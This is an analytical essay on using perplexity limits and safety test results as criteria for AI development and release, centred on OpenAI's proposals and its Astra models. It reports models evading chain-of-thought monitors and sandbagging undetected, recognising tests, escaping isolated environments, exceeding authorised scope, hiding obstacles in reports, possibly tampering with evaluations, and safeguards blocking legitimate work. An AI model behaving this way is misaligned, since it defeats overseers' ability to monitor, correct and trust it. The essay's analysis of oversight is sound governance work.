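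If OpenAI had decided in March 2023 to start a new generation whenever pretraining loss fell by another 0.08, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the next two generations would have begun at 0.83 and 0.75. GPT-5.2 would not have qualified, and neither, on Zvi's account of those years, would GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol probably would have, since Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, puts its base model in the same range as a Microsoft model that scored 0.819. The model that solved open mathematics problems would have missed the 0.75 threshold by 0.01, a gap small enough that rounding could decide whether it qualified.

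Someone at OpenAI could also have objected that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is only half a version. The loss would then have to fall by 0.16 for a whole version, and no model with a loss above 0.75 could have been called GPT-5. The mathematics model might still have belonged to the fourth generation.

Naming models by pretraining loss has the same main fault as the hundredfold compute convention, since neither reflects much of the improvement from post-training. Zvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-5.2 was a far better product than GPT-4 with a rather similar base model, and the version number was right to reflect that improvement.

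Loss looks more useful as a trigger for precautions. A threshold of 0.83 would have triggered extra scrutiny around GPT-5.6, a decimal release, in mid-2026.

### The proposals of November 22 and 30

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first common limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He hopes developers would then use the same framework to set later limits.

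He also asks the leading developers to agree on how they will evaluate models in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 before anyone uses one. This would include shared norms for challenging one another's safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a stated use. He expects today's auditing methods to work less well in that range, as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

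The limit would apply to development, so a lab could not train a model below the agreed loss, whatever it called the model and whether or not it planned to release it. Labs can monitor the loss during a run, so they could stop in time. A compute limit would be easier to plan around, but Pachocki expects AI to speed up pretraining research, perhaps with an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027. If he is right, a lab could stay within a fixed compute limit and still train much stronger models every few months.

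On November 30, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in a post published by OpenAI. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could move as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Labs would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want labs to use it with other evaluations. For the first threshold, they think the criteria should focus on monitorability, or how reliably overseers can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

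| | Pachocki, November 22 | Altman and Brockman, November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first limit | No figure | No figure |
| Measure | Perplexity "and other measurements" | Perplexity "alongside other evaluations" |
| Condition for going further | A monitoring milestone, with one example | Criteria that focus on monitorability |
| Test of that condition | None | None |
| Reviewer | Nobody named | Nobody named |
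| Penalty for crossing early | None | None |

Pachocki offers 0.68 to 0.70 as the range where he expects new abilities, not as the proposed limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters also reported that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman had narrowed the subject of the milestone to monitorability but left the rest open. They also wrote that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

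These are proposals for a commitment, and no lab could break them yet. A milestone such as "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" is especially weak without a test, because a lab could build a new monitor that works badly and call it the successor. A usable version would have to specify who plants the test violations, what share of them the monitor must catch, and at what rate of false alarms.

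Labs may not have much time to write such a criterion. At the pace that Cotra and Denain report for 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about four and a half months and to 0.68 in about six.

### Different tokenizers and different data

Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing labs among the weaknesses of his measure. Part of this difficulty comes from the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Lambert points out that changing the vocabulary size alone can reduce perplexity. With a larger vocabulary, a tokenizer can treat a long word as one token instead of three. The model then makes fewer predictions, but each covers more text and is harder, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is equally good at predicting the text as a whole.

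This could have distorted OpenAI's own curve. Zvi relays a concern that the plot may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.96 on the new scale. GPT-5.2 would then have improved on GPT-4 by around 0.05, whereas the plot shows hardly any difference. Zvi also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Zvi doubts it but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. If OpenAI has kept the same tokenizer since GPT-4o, the change of tokenizer can't explain the fast decline in 2026.

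The usual remedy is to divide by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. Bits per byte converts the loss from nats to bits and spreads it over the bytes of the original file (a byte stores one ordinary letter or symbol):

bits per byte = L / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

A model with a lower loss per token can still be worse at predicting text if its tokens are shorter. For example, lab A's model might have a loss of 0.819 nats per token with tokens that average 4 bytes, while lab B's has a loss of 0.75 with tokens that average 3.5 bytes. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts these losses to 1.18 and 1.08 bits per token. Dividing again by the average bytes per token gives 0.295 bits per byte for lab A and 0.309 for lab B, so lab B's model is worse.

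Microsoft has made the only direct comparison between companies so far. Suleyman announced that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft had permission to use. The model has the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, so the score needed no conversion. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls the model MAI-Base-2 and reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Microsoft pretrained it in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors and was still post-training it in mid-October. A loss score can therefore place a model on a common scale before the finished product exists.

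Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case. For comparisons among more labs, he expects to need bits per byte and different evaluation data. Bits per byte corrects for differences in tokenizers but not in training data. A lab that trained on a lot of code in OpenAI's style would presumably do better on OpenAI's codebase than an equally capable lab that trained mostly on ordinary prose. Pachocki answers that labs will find ways to compare base models once they agree to be transparent. That may be true, but he doesn't propose a method.

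A limit would also give labs a reason to make their losses look high, whereas they would want them to look low if a low loss earned a model a grander name. A lab could raise its loss per token by using a tokenizer that produces longer tokens. If MAI-2 Base's tokens were a quarter longer and the model predicted the text equally well, its loss per token would rise from 0.819 to 1.02, above GPT-3.5's. Measuring loss in bits per byte would prevent this, but a lab could still choose a test text that its models predict poorly. An agreement would therefore need a common test set, which the labs would have to keep out of their training data.

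### Post-training and the unknown floor

Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. A limit on loss alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. He defends the criterion by arguing that pretraining creates latent abilities that later techniques draw out, so a lower loss raises what post-training can achieve. But a lab can't tell from its loss how much of that potential its current techniques have reached, and two companies with equal losses can sell very different products. Microsoft's score puts MAI-2 Base near GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, yet the results that Exame reports from Microsoft's own tests compare it only with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

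Both OpenAI proposals would add other measurements, but neither specifies how to combine them with perplexity. If the limit applied only when loss and test scores had both passed their thresholds, a lab could keep improving a model through post-training as long as its pretraining loss stayed above the threshold. If passing either threshold were enough, the limit would also cover a model that had become dangerous through post-training alone. The second version is safer, but it brings back all the problems of choosing a benchmark.

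Another difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Even a perfect predictor couldn't foresee every variable name a programmer picks, so the lowest possible loss is above zero. Pachocki expects progress on perplexity to appear to slow as models approach this minimum, while smaller improvements correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

The effect on a rule could be large. If the floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.69, though less than half as large, would remove 44% of what remains. If the floor is 0.30, the same two falls remove 25% and 15%. Treaty limits of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 would look evenly spaced, but the last two might correspond to very different levels of model ability, or even be unreachable. So it makes sense that Pachocki wants to agree on one limit and leave the later ones to a common framework.

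### Predicting what appears at a given loss

Zvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extreme risks from AI, said nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki agrees that it was "not at all clear a priori". He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that labs may not be testing for it today. He sees this as a reason to have limits. Labs could prepare a test for an ability they knew was coming, but a general measure can give them reason to be careful before they know what to look for.

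This is a reasonable argument for having a checkpoint, but it can't justify a particular value. If a rival asked why the limit should be 0.70 rather than 0.67, OpenAI could only point to its own experience with earlier models.

Abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, partly because of how tests are scored. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right answer on a multiple-choice question and 0.32 to a wrong one, so it gets the question wrong. If a little more training changes these to 0.33 and 0.31, it gets the question right, though its average error has barely changed. When many questions are this close, the test score jumps.

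Some of this may be more predictable than Yudkowsky's remark implies. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025), challenged the view that forecasts of benchmark performance are unreliable. They found that a simple power law relates the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. Their method predicts test scores directly from the budget, so it offers no particular support for limiting loss. It also requires an existing test, and Pachocki is most concerned about abilities that have none.

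Zvi questions whether the lower loss caused the breakthrough in mathematics. He accepts that OpenAI's model began solving open problems after the upgrade to a loss of 0.76, but many other things about the models were improving over the same period. OpenAI could test the effect of loss by applying the same post-training to several base models with different losses and giving them the same problems. Without such an experiment, the evidence linking a loss of 0.76 to research mathematics is largely OpenAI's account of a single upgrade.

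### Responses from other labs

Suleyman said that Microsoft fully supported OpenAI's initiative and would keep sharing its pretraining progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reports that Altman hopes the field "can agree" to common limits, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang doubts humanity could control fully unconstrained AI self-improvement. Wang's warning is compatible with a limit on loss but doesn't commit Meta to one.

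Google DeepMind's researchers have been less enthusiastic. PYMNTS reports that they said a low score doesn't prove accuracy. This follows from the definition of loss, since a model also lowers its loss by correctly predicting other people's mistakes. It is a stronger objection to using loss as a measure of product quality than to using it as a warning sign. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that on November 30 the company's chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments on the balance. That principle doesn't specify whether the pact would limit loss or anything else a lab can measure.

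Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from entirely taking over its own improvement, and it would govern the overall pace of the most advanced development. One suggested speed limit, according to Ya Libnan, is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to develop the next. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports independent audits of the risk assessments but asks who would decide whether an assessment was good enough, which OpenAI has also left open.

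Zvi had earlier called on Anthropic to publish its perplexity scores or explain why perplexity is a poor metric. He says the company prefers capability evaluations but hasn't named a concrete alternative. He also allows that it may have a legal reason for silence, because it had just sold shares to the public and its statements were restricted until December 14. Its prospectus said that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

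Anthropic's waiting period delays one internal use of a finished model and ends on a known date, even if nobody has learned anything about the model by then. OpenAI's loss limit would stop a lab from training the more capable model, and would last until somebody accepted the evidence on monitorability.

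## Safety evaluation results as criteria for release

Labs' safety frameworks already contain written rules that connect test results to release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the basic practice, in which a company sets risk thresholds beforehand, commits to particular protections at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if the protections aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features that many of these policies share, such as a timetable for testing and an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their capabilities. On paper, these rules are much closer to criteria fixed in advance than OpenAI's version numbers were.

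### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement.

1. Something triggers testing. Usually this is a new model, but a jump in ability during development can do it too.
2. The lab runs capability evaluations. For self-improvement, Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists an initial test that asks the model to work out from code and logs why an OpenAI experiment failed. A second-stage test asks it to shorten the training of a small language model.
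3. Staff compare the results with the thresholds for High and Critical.
4. The level determines when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI doesn't release a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical it must do this during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model.
5. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes separate reports on capabilities and on safeguards, which the group uses to judge the remaining risk and make a recommendation.
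6. OpenAI's management makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* pointed out when the company published this version in April 2025.

Comparing a model with a threshold takes judgment because safety tests often give conflicting results. On OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on those for the High threshold and slightly better overall on those for Critical. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. Two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Zvi suspects that it recognized the tests and held back. OpenAI placed the model at High in biology and began preparing for a later one to reach Critical. That seems sensible given the mixed evidence, but a rule that referred only to "the biology evaluation"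 would have given different results depending on whose evaluation was used.

### Which parts are numbers

The thresholds are mostly qualitative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats the definition of Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets this definition if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or what standard a "hardened" system must meet.

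*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need from its safeguards against misuse. The second complaint is more serious for a release criterion, because the release of a High or Critical model depends on those safeguards.

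OpenAI does include a number in one threshold, the one for Critical capability in self-improvement. A model reaches it if, among other possibilities, it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, but it has never defined a model generation, so the threshold is imprecise even though the fraction is exact.

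The clearest numbers in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy determined when a model had to be tested. The 2025 version, which Anthropic has since rewritten, required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or after six months of improvements in post-training and related methods. It defined the capability thresholds in words; one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

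The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also describes its "critical capability levels" in words. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google's researchers watch for warning signs on individual tests and assess the model more closely when it reaches an alert threshold, so a test score can prompt a closer assessment without determining its outcome.

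All three labs have been more willing to set numbers for their own procedures than for the danger they will accept. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an example in OpenAI's monitoring rules. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI hasn't set a similar numerical limit on how often a released model may cross such a boundary.

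These texts also keep changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, the company made its first Critical designation under the old version.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had published the Critical level more than 16 months before any of its models reached it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached that level. The company designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it on September 3.

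The framework required safeguards during development and again before release. OpenAI acted on the development requirement about three weeks before the formal designation. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and paused many training and testing jobs until their environments met the new standard. It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest release models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to research. The framework therefore seems to have constrained OpenAI, but the company had a separate reason to tighten its controls after OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both reasons together.

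The evidence for the designation came partly from a benchmark and partly from tests by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and in the operating system it got from an ordinary account to full control.

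Strictly speaking, a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI could have argued that Astra still fell short of the definition, but it chose the more cautious reading. A lab under more commercial pressure could have used the same wording to hold off until the model succeeded against more targets. Replacing the description with "90% on ExploitBench" would have removed this discretion, but a model could meet that criterion by recalling memorized answers.

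OpenAI had published no comparable threshold for the safeguards. It concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and supported this mainly with improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of jailbreak tests, which use deceptive prompts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. In a honeypot test, which offers a model the chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried to reach the planted targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large gains, but the post gives no pass mark for either test. Astra would have passed a 90% refusal requirement but failed a 95% one.

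OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI still released Astra, but disclosed these findings prominently and noted that they came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

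In November, Altman and Brockman proposed that the first common limit on AI development should depend mainly on monitorability. If OpenAI had already required each release to be at least as easy to monitor as the last, GPT-6 Astra would have failed. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed too, since the system card passages Zvi quotes describe it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors in some tests. OpenAI had settled in advance what would make a model dangerous enough to need special protection, but it decided how much protection was enough after the model was finished.

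### GPT-6.1 Astra and the bar it missed

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and that it had problems with how it told users about its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes her calling OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment "extremely high".

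The subject of this bar was public knowledge. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra had reported tests of whether the model respected restrictions and stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI's October 7 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate headings for respecting warnings, respecting automatic reviews and "blocker deception", in which a model hides or misrepresents an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task. These headings cover failings close to those Jain described.

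The pass mark doesn't seem to have been public. Jain named neither a test nor a score. Four weeks earlier, *Path to Astra* had called for "a very high standard for alignment" in models with such strong cyber abilities, which is no more exact than an extremely high bar. OpenAI may well have had unpublished numerical thresholds, since it runs what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which can stop a model from entering internal use.

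OpenAI gave up a flagship release when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so its safety bar evidently had some force. But without a published threshold, people outside the company can't tell whether the bar has stayed the same. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. According to its system card, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6.1 Astra's reports to users had been one of the reasons for withholding it. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only a little worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard by November. A published maximum for this behavior would have shown whether the standard had changed.

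Jain also said that a model that stays strictly within its scope may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding this. A bad product could therefore easily pass a rule that covered only violations, because a model that stops at the first difficulty never exceeds its authority. The rule would need at least two criteria, for instance that the model exceed its authorization in fewer than one task in 1,000 and complete at least as many legitimate tasks as its predecessor.

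Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A release criterion that counted only blocked attacks would not account for these disruptions, so a lab could satisfy it by blocking nearly everything.

### How many runs a pass mark needs

Suppose a lab promises to release its next model only if the model exceeds its authority in fewer than 5% of test runs. It finds 3 violations in 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval, the range of real rates reasonably compatible with this result, is about 0.6% to 8.5%. A model with a real rate of 5% would produce 3 or fewer violations in about a quarter of such sets of 100 runs. With 30 violations in 1,000 runs, the interval would be about 2.0% to 4.3%, and the lab could be fairly confident that the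 model was below the limit.

The lab has to specify in its commitment whether the 5% limit applies to the observed rate or to the top of the confidence interval. If it applies to the observed rate, the lab can benefit from running a small test, because a poor model is more likely to pass by luck. If it applies to the top of the interval, the lab has to run enough tests to show that the true rate is likely below 5%.

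For the gravest failures, a lab might demand a clean record. If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
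| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra never attacked the planted targets, and in another test it never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions. The text of *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of runs for either test. Ten runs would be enough to show that Astra differs from Sol, since a model with Sol's 56% rate would have about one chance in 3,700 of completing them without an attempt. To support a claim that Astra makes an attempt less than once in 1,000 such situations, OpenAI would need about 3,000 runs without one.

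That many runs is feasible. For its system card, OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, and found about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as it had for Sol. However, 3,000 runs tell a lab less than the formula suggests if many of them repeat the same task. A rough correction is

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

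where m is the number of runs per task and r measures how alike the results on one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 tasks, 100 runs of each and an r of 0.1, 3,000 runs are worth only about 275. A clean record then supports a failure rate below about 1.1%, which is eleven times the intended limit. A criterion should therefore fix the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

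Requiring zero failures can also block a model that meets the safety limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 runs, a model that fails once in 10,000 is ten times safer than required, but it would still fail at least once in 3,000 runs about 26% of the time. Running about 4,750 tests and allowing one failure would give the same assurance about the limit and reject this model only about 8% of the time. But the lab has to choose this version before testing. If it adds the extra 1,750 tests only after seeing one failure in the first 3,000, it gives itself a second chance to pass, which weakens the assurance.

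Labs also test many versions of a model before they settle on one. If each of five unsafe versions has a 10% chance of passing, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Versions of one model probably share many faults, which would bring the figure down towards 10%. To keep the overall risk at 10% in the independent case, the lab would need a test that each unsafe version passes only about 2.1% of the time. Alternatively, it could develop the model on one set of tests and keep a fresh set for the final version. OpenAI did something similar in Astra's jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data.

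People who want to misuse a model can also try more than once. Astra refused 91.5% of the test requests, leaving 8.5% that it didn't. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time, though the real product has further protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. For its longer jailbreak tests, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. A pass mark for refusals means little until the lab has fixed that budget.

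None of these calculations allow for a model that behaves differently because it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone will grade them. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If this holds more widely, test results are more reliable for ranking two models than for estimating how often either will fail. A lab could then be held more fairly to "safer than the last model" than to a failure rate "below 1 in 1,000", but the comparison is only useful if the last model was safe enough.

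Six days after it released Astra, OpenAI added a note to the system card acknowledging that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Moving the threshold

A lab can also change a test's threshold. For example, it might require staff to report any model that scores at least 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and later lower the threshold to 30%. This makes the rule stricter, because a model that scores 35% now has to be reported. If the test instead measured how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and 50% were the minimum for release, lowering the minimum to 30% would make the rule weaker. To judge such a change, readers need to know what the test measures and what happens at the threshold.

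Even a stricter threshold can mislead people about a trend. Suppose one model scores 45% under the old threshold and its successor scores 40% under the stricter one. If the lab reports only the successor's score, the newer model looks more dangerous even though it scored lower. Publishing both scores would prevent this.

It also matters when a lab changes its reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold before testing a model improves the criterion, but raising it after seeing a score of 45% exempts that model, even if the lab has a good scientific reason, such as a new measurement of how well human experts do. A commitment could allow both kinds of change but require the lab to apply the old threshold to any model it has already begun to test and the new one only from the next model on.

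On September 22, OpenAI noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix, which lets readers compare later models with Astra on the same tests. OpenAI also warns in the card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. A pass mark set in one card would therefore need recalibrating before anyone could apply it to the next.

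### Models in use before release

A test just before release can't prevent harm that a model does while the lab is still using it privately. The models in the July incident were internal versions that the public couldn't use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the effect on outsiders to that of a new aircraft crashing onto people on the ground during a test flight.

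OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before entering the next stage.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
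| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organizations outside OpenAI use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI tries to keep the model off the internet entirely. Once the model is deployed internally and staff use it for their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal computer systems. OpenAI therefore tests alignment and monitorability before internal deployment. Some tests check whether the model gets around safety restrictions, and others replay records of past work in Codex, the company's coding tool, to see how the new model would behave. Astra also went through an initial period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent.

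Internal use can also affect the evidence for release. The GPT-6.2 system card, in a passage that Zvi quotes, warns that a model working on research could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about an experiment. If this happened during internal deployment, a later model could pass its release tests because an earlier one had damaged them. A lab that applied its strictest criteria only at release would then rely on tests that its own models had helped to write.

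Keeping models out of internal use until they are ready for the public would remove this risk, but it would also remove some of the best evidence. OpenAI uses what it learns from staff's everyday work with a model to decide on release, and it reviews the alerts from this period before a public launch. The more practical remedy is to set a separate criterion for each stage and make the one for internal deployment depend on the access the model will get. A lab doesn't need the same evidence for a model that can only read a copy of the source code as for one that can change the code used to train its successor.

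The stage reviews don't yet amount to criteria of this kind. OpenAI has described what the tests cover, and it is prepared to stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short, but it hasn't published the scores that would lead it to do either. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, which leaves open how often it will. It also reports that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's legal compliance document, covers internal models more narrowly. It says OpenAI's processes apply to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

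OpenAI has begun to apply criteria to research as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that labs should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complications. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. They do require developers to track how often a model recognizes a test and to set a level at which this blocks further progress. That requirement could become a proper criterion, but OpenAI hasn't proposed the level.

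*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November the company already required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. These safety cases presumably fall short of the aviation standard that OpenAI had called an aspiration six weeks earlier. A promise that "every run will have a safety case" would therefore need to specify what the case must prove and who can reject it.

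The same report describes Control Room, the system OpenAI uses to stop research jobs. Each job receives an identifying number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. Once a person or monitoring system orders a stop, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets permission.

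OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a model is unusually precise, and OpenAI could be held to it, but it covers only the last part of the process. In a training run on September 20, OpenAI's monitors detected forbidden contact with an outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The job stopped after two and a half hours. Under the rule OpenAI had described in August, staff should have paused a run with a serious violation within 30 minutes unless they could show the alert was false. The 35-second limit wouldn't have shortened that delay, because it applies only after somebody decides to stop the model.

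## The case for binding commitment

A binding commitment would have made OpenAI set the standard for Astra's safeguards before it had the model, and would have attached a penalty to releasing Astra without meeting it. The argument for such commitments has four premises:

1. A lab's incentives shift towards release as the date approaches.
2. People can write adequate criteria before that happens.
3. Rivals and the public behave differently when they know the rule.
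4. The harm that the rule prevents is greater than the cost of its occasional mistakes.

A lab could bind itself even if the premise about rivals didn't hold, as long as it could withstand a delay while they launched, but it would still need the other three premises to hold.

### Why a good plan fails on release day

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained how a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still do worse than if it had followed a fixed rule. Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but not the best one to carry out later.

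The plainest example in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to live. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once houses are standing, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

Two periods are enough to show the problem in Kydland and Prescott's model. People's decisions in the first period, x₁, depend partly on the policy they expect in the second, π₂. By the time the government chooses π₂, x₁ is in the past, so the government ignores how expectations of π₂ affected it. A government that fixed π₂ at the start would take that effect into account. Choosing π₂ later gives the same result as fixing it at the start only if expectations don't influence x₁, or if x₁ makes no difference to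 the final outcome.

Better foresight doesn't solve this. Kydland and Prescott write that the failure is "not due to myopia", because the government in their model considers all the future effects of each choice. It lacks a way to hold itself to the plan later. Governments do manage this with patents. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be efficient, but governments protect the patent anyway, since otherwise people would have less reason to invent.

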